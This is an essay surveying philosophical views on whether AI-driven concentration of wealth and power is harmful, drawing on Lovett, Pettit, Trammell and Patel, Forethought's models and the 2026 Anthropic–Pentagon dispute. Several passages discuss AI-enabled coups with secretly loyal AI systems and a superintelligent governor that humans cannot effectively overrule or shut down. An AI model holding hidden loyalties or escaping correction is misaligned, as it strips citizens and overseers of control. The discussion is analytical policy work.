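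Complete equality would also require an authority that could measure everyone's wealth and keep removing any excess. Its officials would have much more power than other people, which on Lovett's account would be tolerable only if voters reliably punished them in elections for misusing it.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing what the best-off have without giving anything to anyone else. Parfit used it to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, a natural disaster that destroyed the extra resources of the better-off would be good in one way, even though it helped nobody. So would blinding the sighted, because it would remove their advantage over the blind. Egalitarians can say that other values make such changes bad overall, but Parfit objects that the changes are not good in any way.

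Egalitarians can avoid the objection if they are concerned with justice in how people act. As Parfit notes, they can hold that we have reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off.

Lovett accepts the objection as it applies to well-being, but argues that levelling down wealth does benefit someone, because poorer people are less subordinate when the rich have less money to direct them with.

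In the invented society, suppose the government cannot transfer the stronger group's wealth but can destroy 29,900 of its 30,000 units. If it does so, the weaker group can buy no more food or medicine than before, but its chance of winning a contest decided by spending rises from one in 301 to one in two. Where wealth decides contests in this way, levelling it down raises the power of people who have less of it.

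Destroying the wealth is enormously wasteful, because sharing all the units equally would have given each group 15,050. It makes sense only if the wealth cannot be transferred or takes a form that nobody should hold, such as a private army of robots.

Parfit could accept much of this. He lists putting people in the power of others among the bad effects of inequality, and anyone can welcome removing a bad effect without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. Lovett, though, thinks unequal wealth partly consists in unequal power, as well as causing it. The difference matters for someone in the weaker group who never meets a member of the stronger group, enters no contests and gets no offers. Her life is the same before and after the destruction. She has gained something if freedom from subordination is a right, like the right not to have strangers touch her without permission, but very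 little if its value lies in what it prevents.

### Whether a good reason makes unequal power acceptable

Viehoff argues that greater power alone doesn't make someone a social superior. He imagines a society that lets doctors on duty park where others may not, and expects drivers to make way when a doctor's lights are flashing. Another society gives lords the same privileges for their carriages. Viehoff thinks only the lords are social superiors, because the two societies justify the privileges differently. Doctors have them because the arrangement serves everyone's interests, which count equally, whereas lords have them because their society thinks lords matter more.

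The same can be true of political power. Suppose a member of a nomadic tribe happens to meet someone from a rival tribe, and they agree on hunting rules that will bind both tribes for years. The negotiator has made a major decision for the whole tribe without being elected or instructed to. But the tribe follows the rules because it badly needs some, not because it regards the negotiator as more important than anyone else.

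Lovett takes Viehoff to mean that unequal power is acceptable if it is justified by the rights and well-being of the people with less of it. On that reading, wealth gaps that benefited everyone would be harmless, and Lovett offers the benevolent dictator as a counterexample. But Viehoff says the justification must appeal to everyone's interests, not only those of the weaker party, and that it shows only that nobody is a social inferior. Other complaints, such as those about dependence or domination, may remain. So Viehoff could agree that something is wrong with the dictatorship but deny that the problem is one of social status.

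Viehoff also discusses relationships that do seem to require equal power, such as friendship. If one friend always pays for the holiday and therefore insists on choosing where to go, the friendship is defective even if she chooses well. Citizens would have a similar complaint about unequal power if they owed each other what friends do, but Viehoff doubts that the ideals of friendship extend to a whole political community.

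A society could try to justify AI fortunes as it justifies doctors' lights, by arguing that they finance a growing dividend for everyone. On Viehoff's account, the society must actually rely on this justification, and its members must reasonably be able to see it as treating their interests as equally important. Public agreement would be weaker evidence of this than in the doctors' case, because the owners of the main AI systems could influence what people believe about the justification.

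### Offers to people who need nothing

Lovett's argument also depends on people wanting money. He concedes that someone might refuse to guard Musk even for a billion dollars, but says that most people accept such offers because money helps them reach their goals. A generous floor would make these offers easier to refuse. Someone with a secure income, a home and medical care would lose only the extra money by refusing, whereas the patient has to accept the doctor's terms to stay alive.

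How much a floor would help depends on whether people who reach it still want more money. Suppose every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, as economists often assume. Before AI, someone with 3 units could offer to double the wealth of three people with 1 unit each. Afterwards, someone with 30,000 units could make the same offer to 300 people with 100 each. The weaker group's new wealth doesn't protect them, because the number of people a rich person can tempt depends on the ratio between the two fortunes. But if people with 100 units already have everything they want, no offer will tempt them and the ratio doesn't matter.

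Most people would probably fall somewhere in between. AI may make food, clothes and many services very cheap, but it cannot make more of the world's finest beaches, and very rich people could outbid everyone else for them. Anyone who wanted a share of such things would still have a reason to take the money.

Full automation would weaken the argument in another way, because the rich would have less reason to pay people, and people can't refuse a robot guard the way they can refuse a job. Lovett's premise about hiring therefore fits AI fortunes less well than today's fortunes, while the premise that unequal power subordinates people matters more.

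### Fortunes that grow without labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecast how large such gaps could become. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, which kept this source of inequality in check.

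Advanced AI and robots could remove that check by supplying labour as well as tools. Capital would stay productive however much of it there was, and its share of income, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise towards 100 per cent. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but owners of capital would receive far more.

Ownership is much more unequal than income. On the Gini index, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in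 property, mostly their own homes, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house. Trammell and Patel suggest that the index for income could reach 0.95, compared with the highest figure on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep rising after that if some owners saved more or earned higher returns than others. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. Trammell and Patel expect the people who get furthest ahead to be those who start out richest, save most patiently, take enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bust, and can bind their heirs to do the same.

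Even a small difference in returns matters over time. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and reinvest everything, one at 8 per cent a year and the other at 10 per cent, while a third starts with nothing and saves nothing. After 50 years, the first has about $47 million, the second has about $117 million, and the third still has nothing. The first two are both much richer, but the second now has 2.5 times as much as the first, whose share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 29 per cent. After 100 years, the second has 6.3 times as much as the first.

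A sufficientarian would worry only about the third family. On the Power View, the first family also has a complaint, which grows every year even as the family gets richer.

Full automation would also weaken a common defence of large fortunes, which is that letting people keep what they earn encourages hard work that benefits everyone. Trammell and Patel point out that this incentive would be unnecessary if machines did the work. But growth would then depend more on saving, so defenders of large fortunes could argue that taxing capital would make everyone poorer in the long run. Trammell and Patel accept that cost and favour a steep global tax on capital.

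In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital's share of income would get close to 100 per cent. He argues that this requires an extreme condition, either that machines are perfect substitutes for people or that capital keeps accumulating without limit. Unlimited accumulation is difficult because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require a 3 per cent return for waiting, a new machine has to return more than 33 per cent, however many machines already exist. Otherwise investment stops outpacing depreciation, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would meanwhile lower wages.

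This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but a weaker answer to the concern about power. If capital took 75 per cent of income and its ownership stayed as unequal as it is now, owners would still become much richer relative to everyone else. Albrecht also treats inequality as a division between workers and owners, which leaves out inequality among owners. If the two families earned only 3 and 5 per cent and reinvested everything, one would still have 2.6 times as much as the other after 50 years.

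Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone could have every material thing they wanted. He suspects the worry is really about comparison. People feel poor when they see private jets on Instagram, even though the technology that shows them the jets would have amazed the richest person alive fifty years ago. He suggests it would help if the rich left to explore other galaxies, where nobody could see them.

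Relational egalitarians don't have to rely on envy, however, because a king's subjects are still his subjects even if they never think about him. Thompson may be right about distant galaxies for a different reason. Owners too far away to affect anyone would be like the people on the other side of Parfit's uncrossed Atlantic.

Thompson also expects people to keep finding work. Agriculture employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, and new kinds of work took its place. He thinks people will always value art, company and entertainment from other humans. If so, many people would keep earning wages, but the rich would also keep the power that Lovett describes, because they would still be paying others to do what they want.

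In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but doubts the premises. He expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all the capital, so its distribution among humans would hardly matter. Even if humans kept the capital, he sees nothing wrong with a wealth gap in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing while other people owned galaxies. Mowshowitz reports that Patel thinks such a gap would be hard to justify even if everyone else could have a real income of $10 million a year.

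Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because great wealth turns into power. He sees this as a reason to worry about what wealth leads to, and it would lose much of its force if law could keep wealth and power apart. Lovett thinks no law could separate them completely without abolishing wealth, because part of having money is being able to pay people.

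## The view that unchecked power is the harm

On a third view, the harm is power that nobody can check, whoever holds it and however well they treat people. Philosophers call this view republicanism, after the Roman republic and not any modern party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its modern revival to the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. For the Romans, the clearest case of unfreedom was slavery, because even a slave who did as he pleased all his life could do so only while his master allowed it.

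Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, gave three conditions for domination, which Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so "with impunity and at will";
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving or manipulating the person about it, and credibly threatening any of these. Offering a reward doesn't count if the person can refuse, because the offer adds an option and leaves the others as they were. Pettit therefore disagrees with Adam Lovett's Power View, on which a billionaire's ability to hire people is already objectionable power over them.

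The second condition separates domination from actual interference. An employer who could sack a worker for political remarks, but never does, still decides whether the worker may speak. Impunity is a matter of degree, because courts, bad publicity or the prospect of ostracism can each make interference riskier. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs and owning property.

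Pettit judges whether people have enough protection by an "eyeball test". They should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, so a timid person's fear of someone harmless does not count as failing. People who live at another's mercy fail even if they feel no fear, whether because they are defiant or because they learn only years later that someone could have ruined them.

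### Why neither a floor nor equality is enough

Suppose the stronger group in the invented society pays the weaker group its 100 units and can stop the payments whenever it likes. The weaker group then has good reason to defer to the stronger one, even if it lives comfortably. Raising the payment to 1,000 units would give the weaker group more to spend, but it would also lose more if the payments stopped.

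Pettit still thinks people need material support. He wants the state to help those whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly because others could otherwise use their plight to impose contracts that leave them open to domination. A floor of material support can free people from dependence on employers and lenders, but it leaves them dependent on whoever controls it unless the law makes it an entitlement that the payer cannot withdraw at will.

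Pettit's ideal allows large inequalities. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) accepts that everyone may be free to travel even if only some can afford a private plane, and free to speak even if only some have access to the mass media. He adds that there must be some limits on who controls those media. His ideal requires that everyone be equally secure against interference, which takes some redistribution but not equal wealth.

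This makes Pettit an ally of the relational egalitarians, but unlike Kolodny, he doesn't accept that restraint by the powerful can be enough. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted his legal power. Pettit thinks she would remain unfree until the law changed. They also disagree about organisations. Kolodny holds that only another individual can be someone's superior, whereas Pettit holds that a company or a state can dominate people directly, so an AI company could do so even if no single person controlled it.

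Equal power isn't sufficient to prevent domination either. As Adam Lovett notes, Pettit doesn't require the dominating party to be stronger overall. A mugger can dominate a richer and more influential victim in a dark street. Two neighbours who could each poison the other's well without being caught have equal power, but each lives at the other's mercy. If each could expect revenge, neither could act with impunity, and the domination would lessen.

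### Whether the standard is absolute or relative

Pettit says people's safeguards must be both "adequate" and "equal". Adequacy works like a threshold, so once everyone can pass the eyeball test, nobody has a complaint about the remaining differences in wealth. In this respect the view resembles sufficientarianism applied to security.

However, the protection needed to reach that threshold depends on how strong the other party is. Suppose the law fines a member of the stronger group 2 units for silencing someone in the weaker group. If that member has 3 units, the fine takes two-thirds of their wealth. If they have 30,000, it takes one part in 15,000, so interference is almost free, even though the weaker group is now a hundred times richer. To take two-thirds again, the fine would have to be 20,000 units.

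The standard is therefore absolute in form, because it sets a level of security that everyone must reach, but the means of reaching it are partly relative. How relative they are depends on the kind of check. A prison sentence costs a billionaire as many years as anyone else, so it doesn't need to be longer for richer offenders, provided they cannot buy influence over the court. Protection that depends on outspending the stronger party must grow with that party's wealth, and AI could make it unaffordable.

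### Whether domination is everywhere

Kolodny, building on work by Thomas Simpson, objects that if the mere capacity to overpower someone counts as domination, nobody can escape it. Any person's neighbours could overpower them if they all decided to, as could many other groups, and no state could remove every such possibility. An ideal that no society could approach would be a poor guide to what is wrong with any particular concentration of power.

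In reply, Pettit distinguishes a capacity that an agent already has from the possibility that an agent with that capacity will come to exist. Neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not an agent and have no joint power to use. They pose a risk, which matters in proportion to how likely it is. A slave whose master could interfere tomorrow can object to that risk, but also to already being in the master's power, and the second objection holds however unlikely the interference is. Pettit also requires dominators to know what they can do. If every customer in a café is a hostile racist, they jointly dominate a visitor they despise when each knows the rest would back them up, but not when none of them knows this.

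Kolodny raises a related objection about the state. Pettit relies on citizens to restrain the government through elections, courts and protest, but Kolodny argues that a people strong enough to do this could itself oppress any individual. Pettit answers that citizens act together only through the plans their constitution gives them. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Kolodny adds that the people could stop restraining the state and let it harm the individual. Pettit replies that citizens with a plan for checking the government don't thereby have a plan for ceasing to check it.

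The reply works well for unorganised crowds, but less well for a majority that has a party, a leader and a programme aimed at a minority, because that majority does have a plan. To guard against this, Pettit adds a test: people who lose a political decision should have good reason to see it as "tough luck". Someone who finds a prison being built nearby, for example, should be able to think that a fair system working properly would have produced the same result even if no official were hostile to them. Pettit doesn't try to show that real institutions could meet this test.

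The reply also depends on coordination being difficult, and AI could make it much easier. Thousands of copies of an AI system that follow one operator's instructions already share a plan, whereas thousands of strangers may never form one. Under Pettit's distinction, the copies would count as an actual power held by that operator.

### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such power could arise if AI systems replaced soldiers and officials. A small group could then seize a state without the cooperation that coups have always required. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to particular leaders, openly or secretly, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones. The paper's main proposed protections are systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties,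 and wider access.

Pettit doubts that people's ability to withdraw their obedience was ever a dependable check on power. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's power depends on the obedience of his subjects, so they could end it by refusing to obey. Pettit objects that subjects usually have no plan that lets each count on the others to refuse too. But a general can refuse to fire on a crowd without a nationwide plan, and automation would eliminate refusals of that kind.

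On the republican view, the harm would begin before any coup. A president who knew they had an army of loyal machines would dominate the country while still governing lawfully, even if no citizen suspected the army existed. The head of an AI company who might build such an army in five years would not yet dominate anyone, though people would have good reason to worry. By contrast, Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration would not cover the president's army until someone used it.

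Hamilton argues that AI already dominates people on a smaller scale. Advertising and social media algorithms shape what users do and think, and users have little power over the companies behind them. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. This example is weak, because Pettit sees no need for protection against trivial interference, and a spoilt surprise gives nobody much reason for fear. Hamilton's concern about elections is stronger, because companies and foreign actors could use such platforms to influence a country's vote, and national governments struggle to hold either to account.

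### A benevolent governor that nobody can overrule

Wise government by an AI system would not be enough to satisfy republicans. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligent system with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority, and it sincerely tries to do its job. Rost argues that it would still dominate people, because their right to overrule it would be worth little against a system that radically outperformed them.

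The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, replace its leaders, and judge its performance by inflation. Its checks can also compensate for one another, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. Rost thinks these checks would fail together under a superintelligent governor, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate what the governor does. The domination would come from the gap in ability, so no redesign of the institution would remove it.

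Rost considers the objection that a ruler defined as cleverer than everyone was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for sentencing software, central banks and emergency powers. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent governor could pass them.

The argument also needs more support for its step from superior ability to unchecked power. A chess program can beat every human player without having power over any of them. If engineers could build an AI governor that couldn't prevent its own shutdown, citizens would have a real check on it even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. Rost treats building one as an unsolved technical problem, not an impossibility. The check would still be weak if people couldn't tell when to use it, so Rost's conclusion is strongest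 for systems whose results are as hard to judge as their reasoning. Rost also suggests that several such systems might check one another.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have argued, as Hamilton reports, that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or proud. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who deploy the algorithms, since otherwise the software may just transmit its makers' will. The claim that algorithms have no will fits a fixed formula for approving loans better than it fits recent AI systems. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its own representation of them, and an AI system that carries out long tasks unaided plausibly meets that description.

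A slave has reason to fear even a kind master, partly because the master's mood may change. If engineers could prove that an AI system's goodwill would never change, people would not have this reason to fear it. Pettit's other objection would remain, that people can live as they wish only with someone else's permission. Anyone who thinks domination is bad only because it makes abuse likely would have no objection left. In practice, someone would probably keep the ability to retrain the system, and that person or company would then be the master.

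Competition could limit this kind of power. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developers object to it. They argue that the developers coerce the user only if the user cannot easily shop without the assistant or switch to one with different values. If that assistant became the standard way to shop, its developers would impose their moral views on everyone. But a choice among assistants would not protect people whose government used AI against them.

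### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute turned into a public argument about who should control military AI. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense and was the first leading AI company to deploy models on classified government networks. The department insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

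In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic and the government each described the other's control over AI as a power that needed a check. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that authority over the military belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the government was exposing companies to punishment for refusing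 its demands.

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation. According to National Law Review, the statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin found that it didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Lin also ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

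On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would fail to engage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, said contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

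On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. At that point the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the ruling remained in force.

Neither side argued in Pettit's terms. On his theory, power over an organisation such as a ministry or a company matters only because of what it does to individuals. The people with the most at stake were those the government might watch or target, and those who depend on elected leaders to control the armed forces.

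The department's freedom to use other suppliers limited Anthropic's power, which would have been much greater if Claude had been built into weapons that no other model could run. The government answers to courts and voters, which are the kinds of check Pettit wants. But the September ruling lets the government exclude a supplier for building restrictions into its product, without showing bad intent, so the courts are now a weaker check.

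People worried about surveillance could not safely rely on either side. Anthropic's limits were voluntary, and the company said it had already agreed to drop all its other restrictions on the department's use. The department's promise to stay within the law protected people only from what the law forbids. A republican would therefore want the limits written into law, where neither the company nor the department could lift them at will.

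## Views that judge concentration by its effect on the long-run future

A consequentialist judges an arrangement by its results. On the views in this section, neither a guaranteed minimum nor equality matters in itself, so a society where one group has 100 units and another has 30,000 is not wrong in principle. Whether it is harmful depends on what the stronger group does with its 30,000 units. Longtermists think most of what matters ethically lies in the distant future, because so many people could live then, so they treat the effects on people alive today as a small part of the assessment. On their view, a concentration of power that kept everyone comfortable would still be terrible if it led to human extinction or fixed the future on a much worse course than people could have chosen.

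### How many people should share power

*The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million people should share power over the future if the only aim is a near-best outcome. This assumes the powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do today.

The main model, which Forethought credits to the philosopher William MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings, which the model assumes is the right goal. "Rivals" want distant resources just as much, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers" want a good life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest. If the powerholders bid for space, easygoers raise prices nearby, while distant galaxies stay cheap.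 Bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies, so if there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and the two groups have the same average wealth, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

One bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers could therefore secure almost everything. The number of powerholders matters because a larger group is more likely to include a bodhisattva. If the value of the future were instead proportional to the share of powerholders with the right goal, a small random group would do as well on average as a large one, though less predictably.

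If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the expected share of possible value with N powerholders is ½ × (1 − 0.9998^N).

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

At first, each person added to the group raises the chance that it includes a bodhisattva. Once it almost certainly includes one, the next person who cares about distant galaxies is as likely to be a rival as another bodhisattva, so the expected value levels off at a half.

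Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of that subset start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives between 1 bodhisattva in a million people and 1 in 4. With a range this wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same amount of expected value, up to about a million powerholders. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop at a smaller number.

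This standard is relative because only the ratio of the bodhisattvas' wealth to their rivals' matters, so doubling everyone's wealth changes nothing. It is unusual among relative standards because the harm is a worse future, rather than the bodhisattvas' suffering from having less.

### A bargain between people who want little and people who want everything

The model depends on easygoers giving up distant galaxies for little in return. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines this kind of bargain. People's preferences are satiable if extra resources eventually add little to what they value, and insatiable, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear, if the thousandth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first.

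Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority started with very little, because each side gives up something it hardly values. A tiny share of cosmic resources would satisfy the majority, much as Scott Alexander calculates that a material floor would be cheap after enormous growth. Arguments like this helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from under 1 per cent of its potential to between 5 and 10 per cent.

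The bargain can fail in several ways:

- **Too many people want the galaxies.** Very rich people may run out of satiable wants and turn to whatever they still want more of. Someone with 100 units might sell a claim to a distant galaxy for a better house, but the same person with 30,000 might keep it. The terms therefore depend on whether people bargain before or after AI makes them rich.
- **Someone makes threats.** A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extract resources from someone who does. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness.
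- **A majority bans what a minority values most**, even though allowing it would cost the majority little.
- **Power is too concentrated.** A small ruling group may include nobody with the right values, so nobody asks for the distant galaxies on the right terms.

The bargain also protects only people who have something to trade, such as votes or property. A coup could leave easygoers with neither, even if satisfying them would take few resources.

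### If almost everyone is insatiable

Having more powerholders could improve the long-run future even if most of them are rivals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, whoever owns it, and places no value on other people's copies. If they act separately, they all make copies. If they all switch to happy civilisations, each gives up something worth 1,000 and gains a million galaxies worth 1 each, so everyone is 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

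A hundred people couldn't make this deal, because each would give up 1,000 to gain 100. If people value the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, the deal needs at least 1/m participants. Forethought's diversity model assumes that m could be anywhere from 1 down to a millionth, so adding powerholders can again bring gains until there are about a million of them.

Each owner would do even better by not switching while everyone else did. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem, even with superintelligent help, so it favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. The argument doesn't hold for people who always give a fixed share of their wealth to shared causes, because they wouldn't give more if those causes became a better bargain. What everyone agrees on could also turn out to be worthless, or even cruel.

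The last benefit in the Forethought model is better reflection. A lone dictator may hear only flattery, including from AI systems. Having ten to a hundred equals who argue back would mostly solve this. Adding more people, up to about 10,000, improves the odds that someone will develop a rare moral insight or have AI search every known value system for one.

### Destroyers, and the case for worrying most about coups

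Having more powerholders also makes it more likely that one of them is a "destroyer", someone who might want to destroy a great deal or be reckless enough to threaten it. Suppose 1 person in a million is a destroyer, and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero. In the example above, 10,000 powerholders would still achieve an expected 43 per cent of possible value, but a million would achieve only 18 per cent. Forethought's own guesses range from 1 destroyer in 10,000 people to 1 in 100 million, and with these the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. Forethought gives this model less weight because it thinks the other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and prevent it.

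The author concludes from these results that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. In the example, a coup might leave ten people in charge, with an expected 0.1 per cent of possible value. Even a very unequal economy could have a million owners of capital. If no destroyer could act alone, they would achieve 50 per cent under this model, the same as eight billion powerholders would.

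The numbers depend heavily on guesses, and Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably above its range. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who seize it have worse values than average. They also assume that the right morality is insatiable. If extra resources instead add less and less value, diversity probably matters more. Coups also look worse than the model suggests, because ten colleagues from one AI company would be much more alike than ten people chosen at random.

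The conclusion about wealth is less secure. Unequal fortunes don't lower the expected result as long as bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average. But if rivals were nine times richer, the bodhisattvas' expected share would fall from a half to a tenth. Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to get furthest ahead, but both groups have reason to save, so it's unclear which would gain. Great wealth could also help someone stage a coup. The model therefore supports making it the priority to prevent coups, but it doesn't justify ignoring wealth.

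### Whether inequality makes catastrophe more likely

Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that we have reason to reduce inequality whether we care about the next few years, the next few centuries or all of time. They study inequality of income, not wealth, within rich countries, and ask only whether somewhat less of it would be better than the present amount.

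The short-term case is the best supported. Doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whether the household starts at $10,000 or $80,000. An extra dollar therefore raises life satisfaction about eight times as much in the poorer household.

Over centuries, the effect on economic growth could matter more. Schmidt and Juijn rely on an OECD study by Federico Cingano, in which a 0.01 fall in the Gini index is associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. They admit that earlier studies divide about evenly on whether inequality helps or harms growth. In Cingano's data, the damage comes from the poorest 40 per cent falling behind, and the very rich getting richer makes no difference. The link between inequality and growth therefore gives little reason to object to AI fortunes if everyone is guaranteed a generous minimum.

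Their longtermist argument is that inequality raises existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. It has several links, and they are not equally strong:

- **Climate.** Recent studies associate inequality with higher carbon emissions in rich countries, though with lower emissions in poor ones. Schmidt and Juijn don't think climate change is the greatest existential risk, so this link carries limited weight.
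- **Institutions.** Rich elites can capture governments, which then invest less in public goods such as protection against pandemics. This is the link that applies best to AI, because it concerns the people at the top.
- **Polarisation and conflict.** Income inequality has tracked polarisation in the US House of Representatives with a correlation of up to 0.95. Two trends that rise together for decades can do this without either causing the other. Polarisation must then cause conflict, and conflict must cause catastrophe. If each of these three steps had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold one time in eight.
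- **Trust and social norms.** More equal countries tend to have more trust and fewer deaths in natural disasters. Schmidt and Juijn suggest that such societies may also be wiser in handling dangerous technology. But cooperative attitudes could be the cause of the equality.
- **Growth again.** If equality speeds up growth, it could bring dangerous technology sooner, or make societies rich enough to cope with it. Schmidt and Juijn leave this open.

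One objection to the link through institutions is that elites might plan further ahead than voters do. Wealthy donors, for example, already pay for much of the research on existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn answer that reducing income inequality would still leave large fortunes for donors to give away. They add that lobbying usually serves short-term interests, and that a society that gambled on an enlightened elite might be unable to undo that choice.

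The argument can work even if some links fail, as long as the links make catastrophe more likely on balance. That is plausible, but it would show only the direction of the effect. A government choosing between redistribution and, say, better defences against engineered pandemics would also need to know the size.

The argument has unusually wide appeal because nearly every moral view gives some reason to avoid extinction. Utilitarians can accept it, as can people who value knowledge or beauty for its own sake. People who believe in strict rights can treat it as a weighty reason, though one their principles may sometimes override, and some libertarians would still reject redistribution. Sufficientarians can accept it without giving up the negative thesis, because a gap that isn't unjust in itself might still cause a disaster that leaves people with too little.

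### What happens to people who need nobody's approval

The Forethought models mostly treat powerholders' values as independent of their power. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argues that great power tends to make those values worse. Most people have both kind and selfish motives. Others reward them for acting well and punish them for acting badly, and because motives are hard to hide completely, becoming decent is often easier than pretending to be. Good behaviour therefore depends partly on living among others with roughly similar power.

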